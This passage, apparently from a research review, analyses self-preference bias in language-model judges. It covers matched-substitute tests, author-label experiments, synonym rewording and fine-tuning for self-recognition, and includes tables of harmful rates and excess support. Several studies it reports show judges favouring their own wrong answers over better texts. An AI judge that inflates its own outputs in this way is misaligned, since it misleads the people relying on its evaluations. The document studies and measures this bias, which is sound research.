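If the judge gives its own losing answer a probability of 0.62, and gives two substitutes 0.55 and 0.65, the substitutes' average is 0.60 and the difference for that question is 0.02. The final step is a paired t-test on these differences:

$$t=\frac{\text{mean difference}}{\text{standard deviation of the differences}/\sqrt{N}}$$

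where N is the number of losing items. Pairing helps because a hard question affects both votes. The test is one-sided, which means that only a preference for the judge's own answer can count as significant.

The researchers applied the test to 37,448 pairs from nine datasets, with 16 models. They re-ran four earlier studies: the one by Chen and colleagues, the summary experiments by Panickssery and colleagues, Mahbub and Feng's study that disguised authorship, and *Beyond the Surface*. Where the original labels came from a program or an answer key, they used the same kind of label. For the news summaries, GPT-5.2 decided which text was better.

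### Three kinds of result

The table shows some of the 54 combinations of judge and task in the paper's main results. Support is the average probability, in percent, that the judge gives to a text. The substitutes' support is calculated as the support for the judge's own answers minus the published excess.

| Judge and task | Support for own losing answer | Support for substitutes | Excess | Losing items | p-value |
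|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1 | 34.1 | 20.0 | 20 | 0.0004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 49.7 | 40.3 | 9.4 | 29 | 0.051 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, facts | 67.6 | 50.5 | 17.1 | 66 | below 0.0001 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 35.5 | 35.2 | 0.3 | 145 | 0.42 |
| Gemma-2-9B, general instructions | 43.5 | 20.6 | 22.9 | 324 | below 0.0001 |
| GPT-4, CNN news summaries | 49.2 | 67.0 | −17.8 | 59 | 1.00 |

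Llama-3.1-8B is the clearest case of a judge that is only unsure. It picked wrong answers about a third of the time, almost regardless of whether it had written them. Qwen2.5-72B still supported its own wrong solutions much more than those of other models. GPT-4, by contrast, preferred the substitute summaries to its own.

The excess was significant in 28 of the 54 rows. If no judge had any self-preference, a 5% test would give about three significant rows by chance, so the results do not support the view that self-preference is entirely an artefact. In 21 rows, the excess was zero or negative.

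The test changes the ranking of judges on general instructions, as it did in programming. Qwen2.5-0.5B had the highest harmful rate of the eight judges, 49.8%, but an excess of −0.2 points. Qwen2.5-32B had the lowest harmful rate, 22.3%, but the second-largest excess, 11.9 points. In the paper's running text, Llama-3.1-8B falls from 49% to 3.2% on this task, but the table has 39.1% and 6.8%, which match the percentage change printed beside them.

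The re-run also helps explain the 100% harmful rate that Chen and colleagues found for Qwen2.5-72B against Mistral-7B in mathematics. The judge gave its own wrong solutions 99.6% support and the substitutes 94.7%, so almost all of the apparent self-preference would have occurred with another author's text.

### What the 89.6% means

Roytburg and colleagues report that judge uncertainty accounts for 89.6% of measured self-preference on average. They calculate the reduction in each row as the difference between the harmful rate and the excess, divided by the harmful rate. The excess is itself the support for the judge's own answers minus the support for the substitutes, so the formula simplifies to

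$$\text{reduction}=\frac{\text{support for substitutes}}{\text{support for own losing answers}}$$

A reduction of 89.6% therefore means the judges supported the substitutes about 90% as much as their own losing answers. For the earlier invented judge, with rates of 40% and 35%, the reduction is 35/40, or 87.5%.

This reduction partly reflects a change of baseline. A judge has a harmful rate of zero only if it never picks a worse text, but it has an excess of zero if it treats its own text like the others. Suppose an unbiased judge picks any author's losing answer 30% of the time. Its harmful rate is 30%, its excess is zero and its reduction is 100%, although there was no self-preference to remove. Now suppose another judge picks substitutes 40% of the time and its own losing answers every time. It could not favour itself more strongly against those substitutes, yet the formula would still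 give a 40% reduction.

The average also appears to leave out the four news-summary rows, because the other 50 average 89.5% and all 54 average 93.5%. A row with 20 items counts as much as one with 2,341. Negative excesses count as reductions of more than 100%, up to 167% for Llama-3.2-3B on factual questions. Capping each row at 100% would lower the average over the 50 rows to 85%.

The excess is easier to interpret in percentage points. In those 50 rows, the judges gave their own losing answers 38.8% support on average, 4.8 points more than they gave the substitutes. That advantage could still affect a close ranking.

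The excess was not significant in 26 of the table's 54 rows, or 48%. In a summary for general readers on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, Roytburg and colleagues write that the signature of true self-preference is absent in 89.6% of reported instances. The table does not support this claim, because 89.6% is an average reduction, not a share of instances.

### Losing answers that are not equally bad

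The test assumes that the judge's losing answer and the substitutes are equally easy to reject, but the matching does not guarantee this. *Judging the Judges* (2024) found that GPT-4 and Llama-3 70B had particular trouble detecting answers that contained only part of the required information. GPT-4 was relatively good at catching answers that listed too few items, while Llama-3 70B was worse at this. A judge may therefore prefer one wrong answer to another because the preferred answer's error is harder to notice.

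This could explain the result for GPT-4's summaries. The substitutes came from Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B, which are all newer than GPT-4 and may write better summaries. A substitute that narrowly lost to the rival would deserve more support than a GPT-4 summary that lost badly. The −17.8 points are therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 undervalues its own writing, and GPT-4 could even prefer it.

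Unequal errors could also create an excess for strong judges. The best model in a group has mostly weaker models as substitutes, and their wrong answers may contain more obvious mistakes. On factual questions, the excess for the Qwen2.5 judges rose steadily with size, from 2.8 points for the smallest to 19.3 for the largest. Self-preference that grows with ability would produce this pattern, but so would errors that become more persuasive with ability.

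Roytburg and colleagues answer that a much stronger substitute would rarely fail the same questions as the judge, so it would contribute few items. To check this, they compared each judge's win rate with the average win rate of its substitutes, weighted by how often each substitute was used. The correlation was 0.85, and most points were near the line of equal win rates. This shows that strong judges tend to have strong substitutes, but the texts in a given comparison could still differ in how wrong they are.

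Multiple-choice questions raise a further problem. Suppose the right answer is B, the judge wrote C and the substitute wrote D. If the judge still believes the answer is C, it will prefer its own text to the substitute's, but it would also prefer a C written by any other author. The excess then measures a repeated mistake. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that the strong results on factual questions may come from learned preferences for certain ways of arguing, but agreement with the judge's own mistake could have the same effect.

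One of their additional checks addresses this directly by keeping only substitutes with the same final answer as the judge, so that only the reasoning differs. Another uses only the two substitutes closest to the judge in overall accuracy. The table shows five of the 11 judges, with the excess in percentage points averaged over mathematics, facts and programming. Standard errors are in parentheses.

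| Judge | All substitutes | Same final answer | Two closest in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.8 (1.7) | 7.9 (2.5) | 7.9 (3.8) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 11.6 (1.7) | 11.8 (2.4) | 3.9 (3.9) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.4 (1.8) | 13.5 (2.3) | 2.1 (3.2) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5 (1.9) | −5.4 (2.8) | −3.7 (4.2) |
| Gemma-2-27B | −6.8 (1.8) | −4.1 (2.7) | 3.2 (3.8) |

The column for the same final answer gives the study's best evidence of self-preference. The three judges at the top favoured their own version of a wrong answer by 8 to 13 points, which belief in a particular wrong answer cannot explain. Their explanations may still have been more convincing than the substitutes'. With the two closest substitutes, only Qwen2.5-72B has an excess more than two standard errors above zero.

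Roytburg and colleagues describe these checks as consistent in direction, with the sign changing for two judges, but in their table it changes for four judges under at least one check. The table's first column also conflicts with the main results. It lists −6.8 for Gemma-2-27B, which has a positive excess on all three tasks in the main results. A weighted average of three positive numbers can't be negative, so the two tables must come from different calculations.

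### Substitutes from the judge's own family

If a judge favours its whole family, a substitute from that family will get some of the same advantage. Suppose authorship raises the judge's support for its own text by 10 points and its support for a sibling model's text by 6. The test would then find an excess of only 4 points. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found signs of family preference among judges that handle images as well as text. The score was positive in nine of the 12 pairings in which one Qwen-based model judged another.

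Roytburg and colleagues repeated their analysis without substitutes from the judge's family. The average excess rose from 2.0 to 2.3 points, a small change in the expected direction. This is an average over all judges, so the change could still be larger for Qwen, which supplied more of the judges than any other family.

The same check included the pairs that the judge's own answer had won, which the main test leaves out. On these pairs, the judges supported their own answers no more than other models' winning answers, with an average difference of −0.1 points. This suggests that self-preference doesn't inflate support for answers that deserve to win, although a small effect would be hard to detect when a judge already gives nearly all its support to the better text.

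### Too few failures

A strong judge loses on few items, so the test has few to use. Fourteen of the 54 rows have between 20 and 70 such items. The excess of 20.0 points for Qwen2.5-72B in mathematics is based on 20 items, and its p-value implies a standard error of about 5 points. The 95% interval is therefore roughly 10 to 30 points, which is good evidence that the excess is positive but leaves its size uncertain.

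A non-significant result from so few items does not show that a judge is fair. For Qwen2.5-7B in mathematics, the measured excess of 9.4 points is compatible with a true excess between about −2 and 21 points. If the differences vary as much as they do for Qwen2.5-72B, a study needs roughly 120 losing items to have an 80% chance of detecting a real excess of 5 points. A judge that solves nearly all of a question set will have too few losing items, so the researcher has to find harder questions that the rival can still answer.

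Larger rows have a different weakness. The row for Qwen2.5-7B on general instructions has 2,261 items, but the re-used data covers only 500 instructions, so the same instruction must appear several times. The t-test treats these repeats as independent, so its p-values are probably too small. Clustering by instruction would matter little for an excess of 20 points, but six of the 28 significant rows have p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 and might not remain significant if they contain similar repeats.

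### Whether the judge was really uncertain

A similar level of support for both wrong answers shows that authorship mattered little, but not that the judge was guessing. It may have been confidently wrong about both. Roytburg and colleagues therefore measured the entropy of the votes, which for a probability p is

$$H=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is 1 when the judge is evenly divided, 0.47 when it gives one text 90%, and 0 when it is certain. In about two thirds of the combinations of judge and task, votes had higher entropy on questions the judge had lost than on those it had won. This supports the idea that failed questions make judges less certain, though the average difference was only about 0.1.

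The researchers also found a correlation of 0.85 between a judge's entropy on its own losing answers and its entropy on the substitutes. They take this as evidence that uncertainty, not self-preference, drives the votes. The argument is weak because entropy doesn't show which answer the judge favors. If a judge puts 30% probability on the substitute in one comparison and 70% on its own answer in the other, its entropy is 0.88 in both, even though authorship moved its vote by 40 percentage points.

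Letting a judge reason before its verdict should help if the problem is uncertainty. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning lowered the harmful rate in mathematics, but Roytburg and colleagues describe its effect on self-preference as inconsistent and report a rise on factual questions. In their tables, with reasoning, the harmful rate on factual questions rose for four of the five judges, while the excess fell for all five. For Llama-3.3-70B, the harmful rate rose from 65.4% to 68.2% and the excess fell from 23.3 points to 9.7. The comparison is rough because the two runs included very different numbers of items, 58 and 591 for this judge.

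Krumdick and colleagues recommend giving the judge a correct answer written by a person. In their experiments, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with people more closely when given good reference answers than GPT-4o did when given model-written ones. Good reference answers would reduce harmful verdicts whether they come from bias or uncertainty, because a small preference for its own text rarely changes a judge's verdict when it knows which answer is right. This makes them a good remedy, but they cannot show which of the two caused the errors.

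### Combining the substitute with outside judges

The matched substitute holds the judge's ability constant but lets the text vary, while *The Judge Is Not Impartial* holds each answer fixed and changes the judge. A researcher can combine the two methods by also showing the judge's losing answer and the substitute to outside judges.

Suppose a judge supports its own losing answers 20 points more than the substitutes, and outside judges also support those answers 12 points more. The texts probably account for 12 of the 20 points, because the errors in the judge's own answers are harder to spot. The remaining 8 points are a better estimate of self-preference than the full 20. The outside judges should be ones that failed the same questions, since a judge that knows the solution would reject both wrong answers and show no gap between them.

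## Changing the cues to authorship

A matched substitute changes the text, and an outside judge changes the judge. An experiment with author labels changes neither. The researcher shows a judge the same text twice, once labelled as the judge's own and once as another author's. If the text's quality adds q to the judge's log-odds of picking it, and the labels add a_own and a_other, then

$$L_{\text{own}}-L_{\text{other}}=(q+a_{\text{own}})-(q+a_{\text{other}})=a_{\text{own}}-a_{\text{other}}$$

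Quality cancels because the text is identical word for word, so the researcher needs no control variables and no outside label.

A label experiment measures the effect of telling a judge who wrote each text. Most judges are not told, so the label effect matters in ordinary judging only if the judge can tell which text is its own, an ability called self-recognition. Suppose a judge attributes 60% of its own texts to itself, but also 40% of other models' texts. If its preference followed these attributions, only a fifth (0.6 − 0.4) of the label effect would appear without labels. A judge may also favour a familiar style without recognising it as its own, and a label experiment would not measure that preference.

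### Labels without model names

Chae and colleagues added labels to the sets of story elements that their ten judges had already rated without labels. For each judge, they formed 40 pairs, each combining one of the judge's own sets with a set from another model that the judge had rated almost equally. They labelled every set both ways, once as the judge's own selection and once as that of "another language model". The table gives the average ratings on the seven-point scale.

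| Who selected the set | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the rating by 0.43 points, and the true source changed it by 0.02. The effect of the true source is small partly because of the matching, but the label effect does not depend on the matching, because each set is compared with itself.

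All ten judges gave higher ratings under the "own" label, by between 0.19 points (Llama 4 Maverick) and 0.65 (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B). Chae and colleagues also compared these ratings with the earlier unlabelled ones. Six judges raised their ratings for sets labelled as their own and lowered them for the others. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised ratings for the "own" sets, while GPT-5.5 only lowered ratings for the others.

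These directions are less certain than the overall effect. The labelled prompt also included a statement, absent from the unlabelled prompt, that the elements had been chosen as the most useful for writing a story. This statement might explain why Llama 4 Maverick's ratings fell under both labels. The phrase "another language model" also reveals that a machine made the selection, and Chae and colleagues cite research in which judges preferred texts labelled as human or expert work. A third label naming a human author would show how much of the penalty applies to machine work in general.

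The researchers repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals, after a model outside the panel had rewritten them all in one style. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall rating by 0.20 points and the novelty rating by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility rating by 0.12. A judge that simply favoured anything labelled as its own would not have rated feasibility lower. The label may instead have activated a view of the judge's own ideas as original but hard to carry out.

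### Labels with model names

Labelling texts with real model names adds the effect of a brand's reputation. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write a short blog post for ten titles. Each model then picked the best of the three posts for every title, with no labels, true labels or one of two sets of false labels.

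Gemini picked its own posts 45% of the time without labels, but only 11% when they were labelled Gemini. When the same posts were labelled Claude, it picked them 51% of the time. Claude picked its own posts 47% of the time without labels, 60% when they were labelled Claude, 54% when labelled ChatGPT and 18% when labelled Gemini. Saraf and colleagues write that the judges favoured posts they believed to be their own, but Gemini picked its posts less often under its own name, and Claude picked its posts more often under ChatGPT's name than without labels. A good reputation for Claude and a bad one for Gemini would explain these results better than self-preference does.

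The study is small, with only 30 posts, and reports no margins of error. All three labels also changed at once, so a post could gain votes because a rival had received a bad label. But the effects are large enough to show that a named label cannot isolate the difference between self and other. Training in modesty would cause a similar problem, because a model trained to play down its own work might look self-critical with true labels and still favour its own style without them.

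Panickssery and colleagues had used named labels in 2024 on summaries of news articles from the XSUM and CNN/DailyMail collections. They showed each pair once with the correct names and once with the names swapped. The method that separated content from position also works here. Half the sum of the two log-odds gives the preference for the text, and half the difference gives the preference for the name.

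On XSUM, GPT-4's average support for its own summary was 0.73 with correct names and 0.32 with swapped names. In log-odds, this gives an effect of roughly 0.12 for the text and 0.87 for the name, so GPT-4 mostly followed the name. On CNN/DailyMail, its support was 0.94 with correct names and 0.89 with swapped names, which gives 2.42 for the text and only 0.33 for the name. The text effect includes any real advantage in quality that GPT-4's summaries had.

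Llama 2's results are harder to interpret. Its support for its own XSUM summaries was 0.51 without names, 0.82 with correct names and 0.83 with swapped names. A preference for its own name would have raised the second figure and lowered the third. The names must have affected Llama 2's judgments in some other way, which is a reason to include an unlabelled condition in any label experiment.

### Replacing two words

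Rewording changes the cues in the text itself, so it comes closer to ordinary judging than using a label does, but it doesn't keep the text fixed.

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested five judges on multiple-choice questions about long passages. Each answer had a choice and a short reason, and they kept only pairs of answers in which exactly one choice was correct. A model that was not among the five judges then replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms.

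The harmful rate fell for all five judges. Mahbub and Feng give exact figures for four other judges, shown here in percent. The harmful rate is 100 minus the published accuracy on pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong.

| Judge | Harmful rate, original | Harmful rate, reworded | Own text recognised, original | Own text recognised, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 73.2 | 66.5 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
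| Kimi-K2 | 71.2 | 67.8 | 67.0 | 65.9 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 71.7 | 68.6 | 76.2 | 72.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.2 | 42.8 |

The researchers attribute the drop to weaker self-recognition. In the pairs that the judge's answer should have lost, recognition and preference had a correlation of 0.63. The table supports this explanation only weakly, because Mistral-Small had the largest drop in its harmful rate even though it hardly ever recognised its own answers to begin with.

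A clumsy synonym could also make the answer worse, so Mahbub and Feng checked for this in three ways. Each judge's preferences changed less when other models' answers were reworded than when its own were. They also used OpenAI's o3 as a stand-in for human readers and found little change in quality. Finally, they hired 30 people to compare 500 answers before and after rewording, with five people per answer, and found no significant preference for either version.

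The human check was reasonably sensitive. To explain the drops in the table, the synonyms would have to move an otherwise even choice by about 4 to 8 percentage points. With 2,500 judgments, the margin of error is 2 points if they were all independent and about 4 points if the five people always agreed. People might still overlook a flaw that affects a model.

The researchers dropped every pair in which the judge's choice changed with the order of the answers, which creates a separate problem. Suppose a judge picks its own wrong answer in 71 of 100 consistent pairs, and rewording makes ten of those 71 verdicts inconsistent. The harmful rate drops from 71% to 61/90, or 68%, although the judge has not picked the correct answer any more often. Counting each reversal as half a point would avoid this.

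The matched-substitute test also raises doubts about how much self-preference there was to remove. On the same question set, Roytburg and colleagues found an excess of 6.5 points for Llama-4-Scout, but −6.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and −7.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. The last two judges supported other models' wrong answers more than their own, so a drop in their harmful rate is not clear evidence that self-preference fell.

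Programming tasks allow a stricter check on quality. Mahbub and Feng had a model restyle the judges' faulty programs and discarded the 2% whose test output changed. The harmful rate usually fell or stayed the same. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama-3.3-70B's rate fell from 77% to 45%, though judging by the percentages there were only about 22 pairs. Its self-recognition in those pairs stayed at 14%, so something other than recognition probably caused the change.

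### When paraphrase reverses the effect

If a judge relies on style to favour its own text, giving both texts the same style should remove the preference. Mahbub and Feng tried this by having the judge paraphrase its rival's answer, but self-recognition and harmful self-preference both increased.

They suggest that the judge picked the answer it agreed with because the two answers no longer differed in style. This is plausible for multiple-choice questions, where a judge may repeat its own mistake, as in the matched-substitute test.

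Paraphrasing may also have lowered the quality of the rival's answer, which was the only one altered. A judge that had misunderstood the passage might have weakened the rival's correct reasoning while rewriting it. The human ratings tested the synonyms, so they cannot rule this out.

To separate style from agreement, the researchers had the judge write a reason for the rival's correct choice and the rival write one for the judge's wrong choice. The three stronger judges then picked the correct choice more often, while the two weaker judges picked it less often. The stronger judges' result suggests that their own style influenced them more than their original opinion. However, stronger models may also write more convincing reasons, and a correct choice is easier to defend, so the same result could occur without any preference for their own style.

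Results from other tasks support the idea that agreement can look like self-preference. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed two published experiments in which every model judged texts by every other model. In one, five models chose between human and machine descriptions of the same products, papers and films. They picked their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than expected (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6), given the general appeal of each author's texts and each judge's general preference for machine text. In the other, four models answered questions using either a retrieved passage or one that a model had written, and the excess for their own passages was 14.8 points. A passage that a model writes to answer a question restates the answer it would already give, so a model that uses its own passage is also using one it agrees with. The second experiment also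 found a similar excess for passages from the same model family.

Paraphrasing does not always backfire. Żatuchin notes that in *Beyond the Surface*, rewriting both answers in one style cut self-preference by a third to a half. Most of the tasks there had no single correct answer for the judge to agree or disagree with.

### Training a judge to recognise its own text

A third intervention changes the judge instead of the texts. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which means they trained the existing models further on a small set of examples. Each example contained two summaries of one article, and the model had to pick the one it had written. They then measured recognition and preference on 500 articles left out of the training. As a control, they trained other copies to pick the longer summary, the more readable one, or the one with more vowels.

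The table shows GPT-3.5's average support for its own CNN/DailyMail summary when asked which summary it wrote and which it preferred.

| Training | Recognition | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Recognise own summary (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Recognise own summary (XSUM) | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Pick the longer summary | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Pick the one with more vowels | 0.18 | 0.17 |
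| Pick the more readable one | 0.62 | 0.63 |

Preference rose and fell with recognition, and the effects of training on one collection carried over to the other. Panickssery and colleagues take this as initial evidence that recognition causes preference. They note that results from the control tasks lie on the same line, so the relationship isn't limited to training on recognition.

But the control tasks also suggest a simpler explanation, that a trained model may keep making the choice it was trained to make whatever the question is. The two questions used almost the same prompt, with two summaries and an answer of "1" or "2", so a model trained to pick the longer summary may do so for both. If GPT-3.5's own summaries are usually the shorter ones, both scores would then drop to about 0.2, as they did. Similarly, a model trained to point to its own summary may still pick it when asked which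 one it prefers. Asking the trained models an unrelated question, such as which summary mentions more places, would test this. If they still picked their own summary, the training would have taught them a response to the format rather than a reason to prefer their own text.

Llama 2 does not show the pattern clearly. After it was trained on 500 XSUM articles, its recognition score on XSUM was 0.45 and its preference score was 0.49, both slightly lower than before.

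The researchers ruled out the possibility that training had improved the models' writing and so justified a stronger preference. Judges gave the trained models' new summaries average support of 0.46 against the old ones. In a separate check, people preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time, while GPT-4's own judgments favored its summaries by larger margins. Neither check shows whether training damaged the judges' ability to assess quality. To find out, the researchers could test the judges on human-labeled pairs written entirely by other models, both before and after training.

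The models are now old, and self-recognition may not be a general ability. Żatuchin cites two later studies that found no consistent self-recognition across ten models.

### Varying predictability at equal quality

None of these interventions isolates the effect of familiarity, Wataoka and colleagues' explanation for self-preference. Replacing words with synonyms probably makes a text less predictable to the model that wrote it, but Mahbub and Feng do not report by how much. The experiment Awuni and colleagues proposed would deliberately change predictability while keeping quality the same.

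A researcher would write several versions of each text with the same facts and reasoning, calculate each version's perplexity for the judge, and have people rate the versions without knowing their source. The judge would then compare two versions that people rated as equal but that differ in perplexity. Including texts by the judge and by other models would show whether authorship still affects the judge's choice when perplexity is equal.

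A second judge would make the experiment less dependent on the ratings. The researcher would select pairs in which the first version is more predictable to judge A and the second to judge B. Subtracting one judge's log-odds from the other's would then remove any remaining quality gap, assuming, as in the earlier comparisons between judges, that both are equally sensitive to quality.

Awuni and colleagues estimated that a likelihood advantage of one standard deviation adds 0.144 to the log-odds of a text being chosen, which would raise a 50% chance to only 53.6%. By the earlier formula, the experiment would need at least 31/0.144², or about 1,500, independent pairs to detect an effect of that size.

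No study discussed so far has run this experiment. Pombal and colleagues compared texts of similar perplexity but did not change the perplexity of any text.
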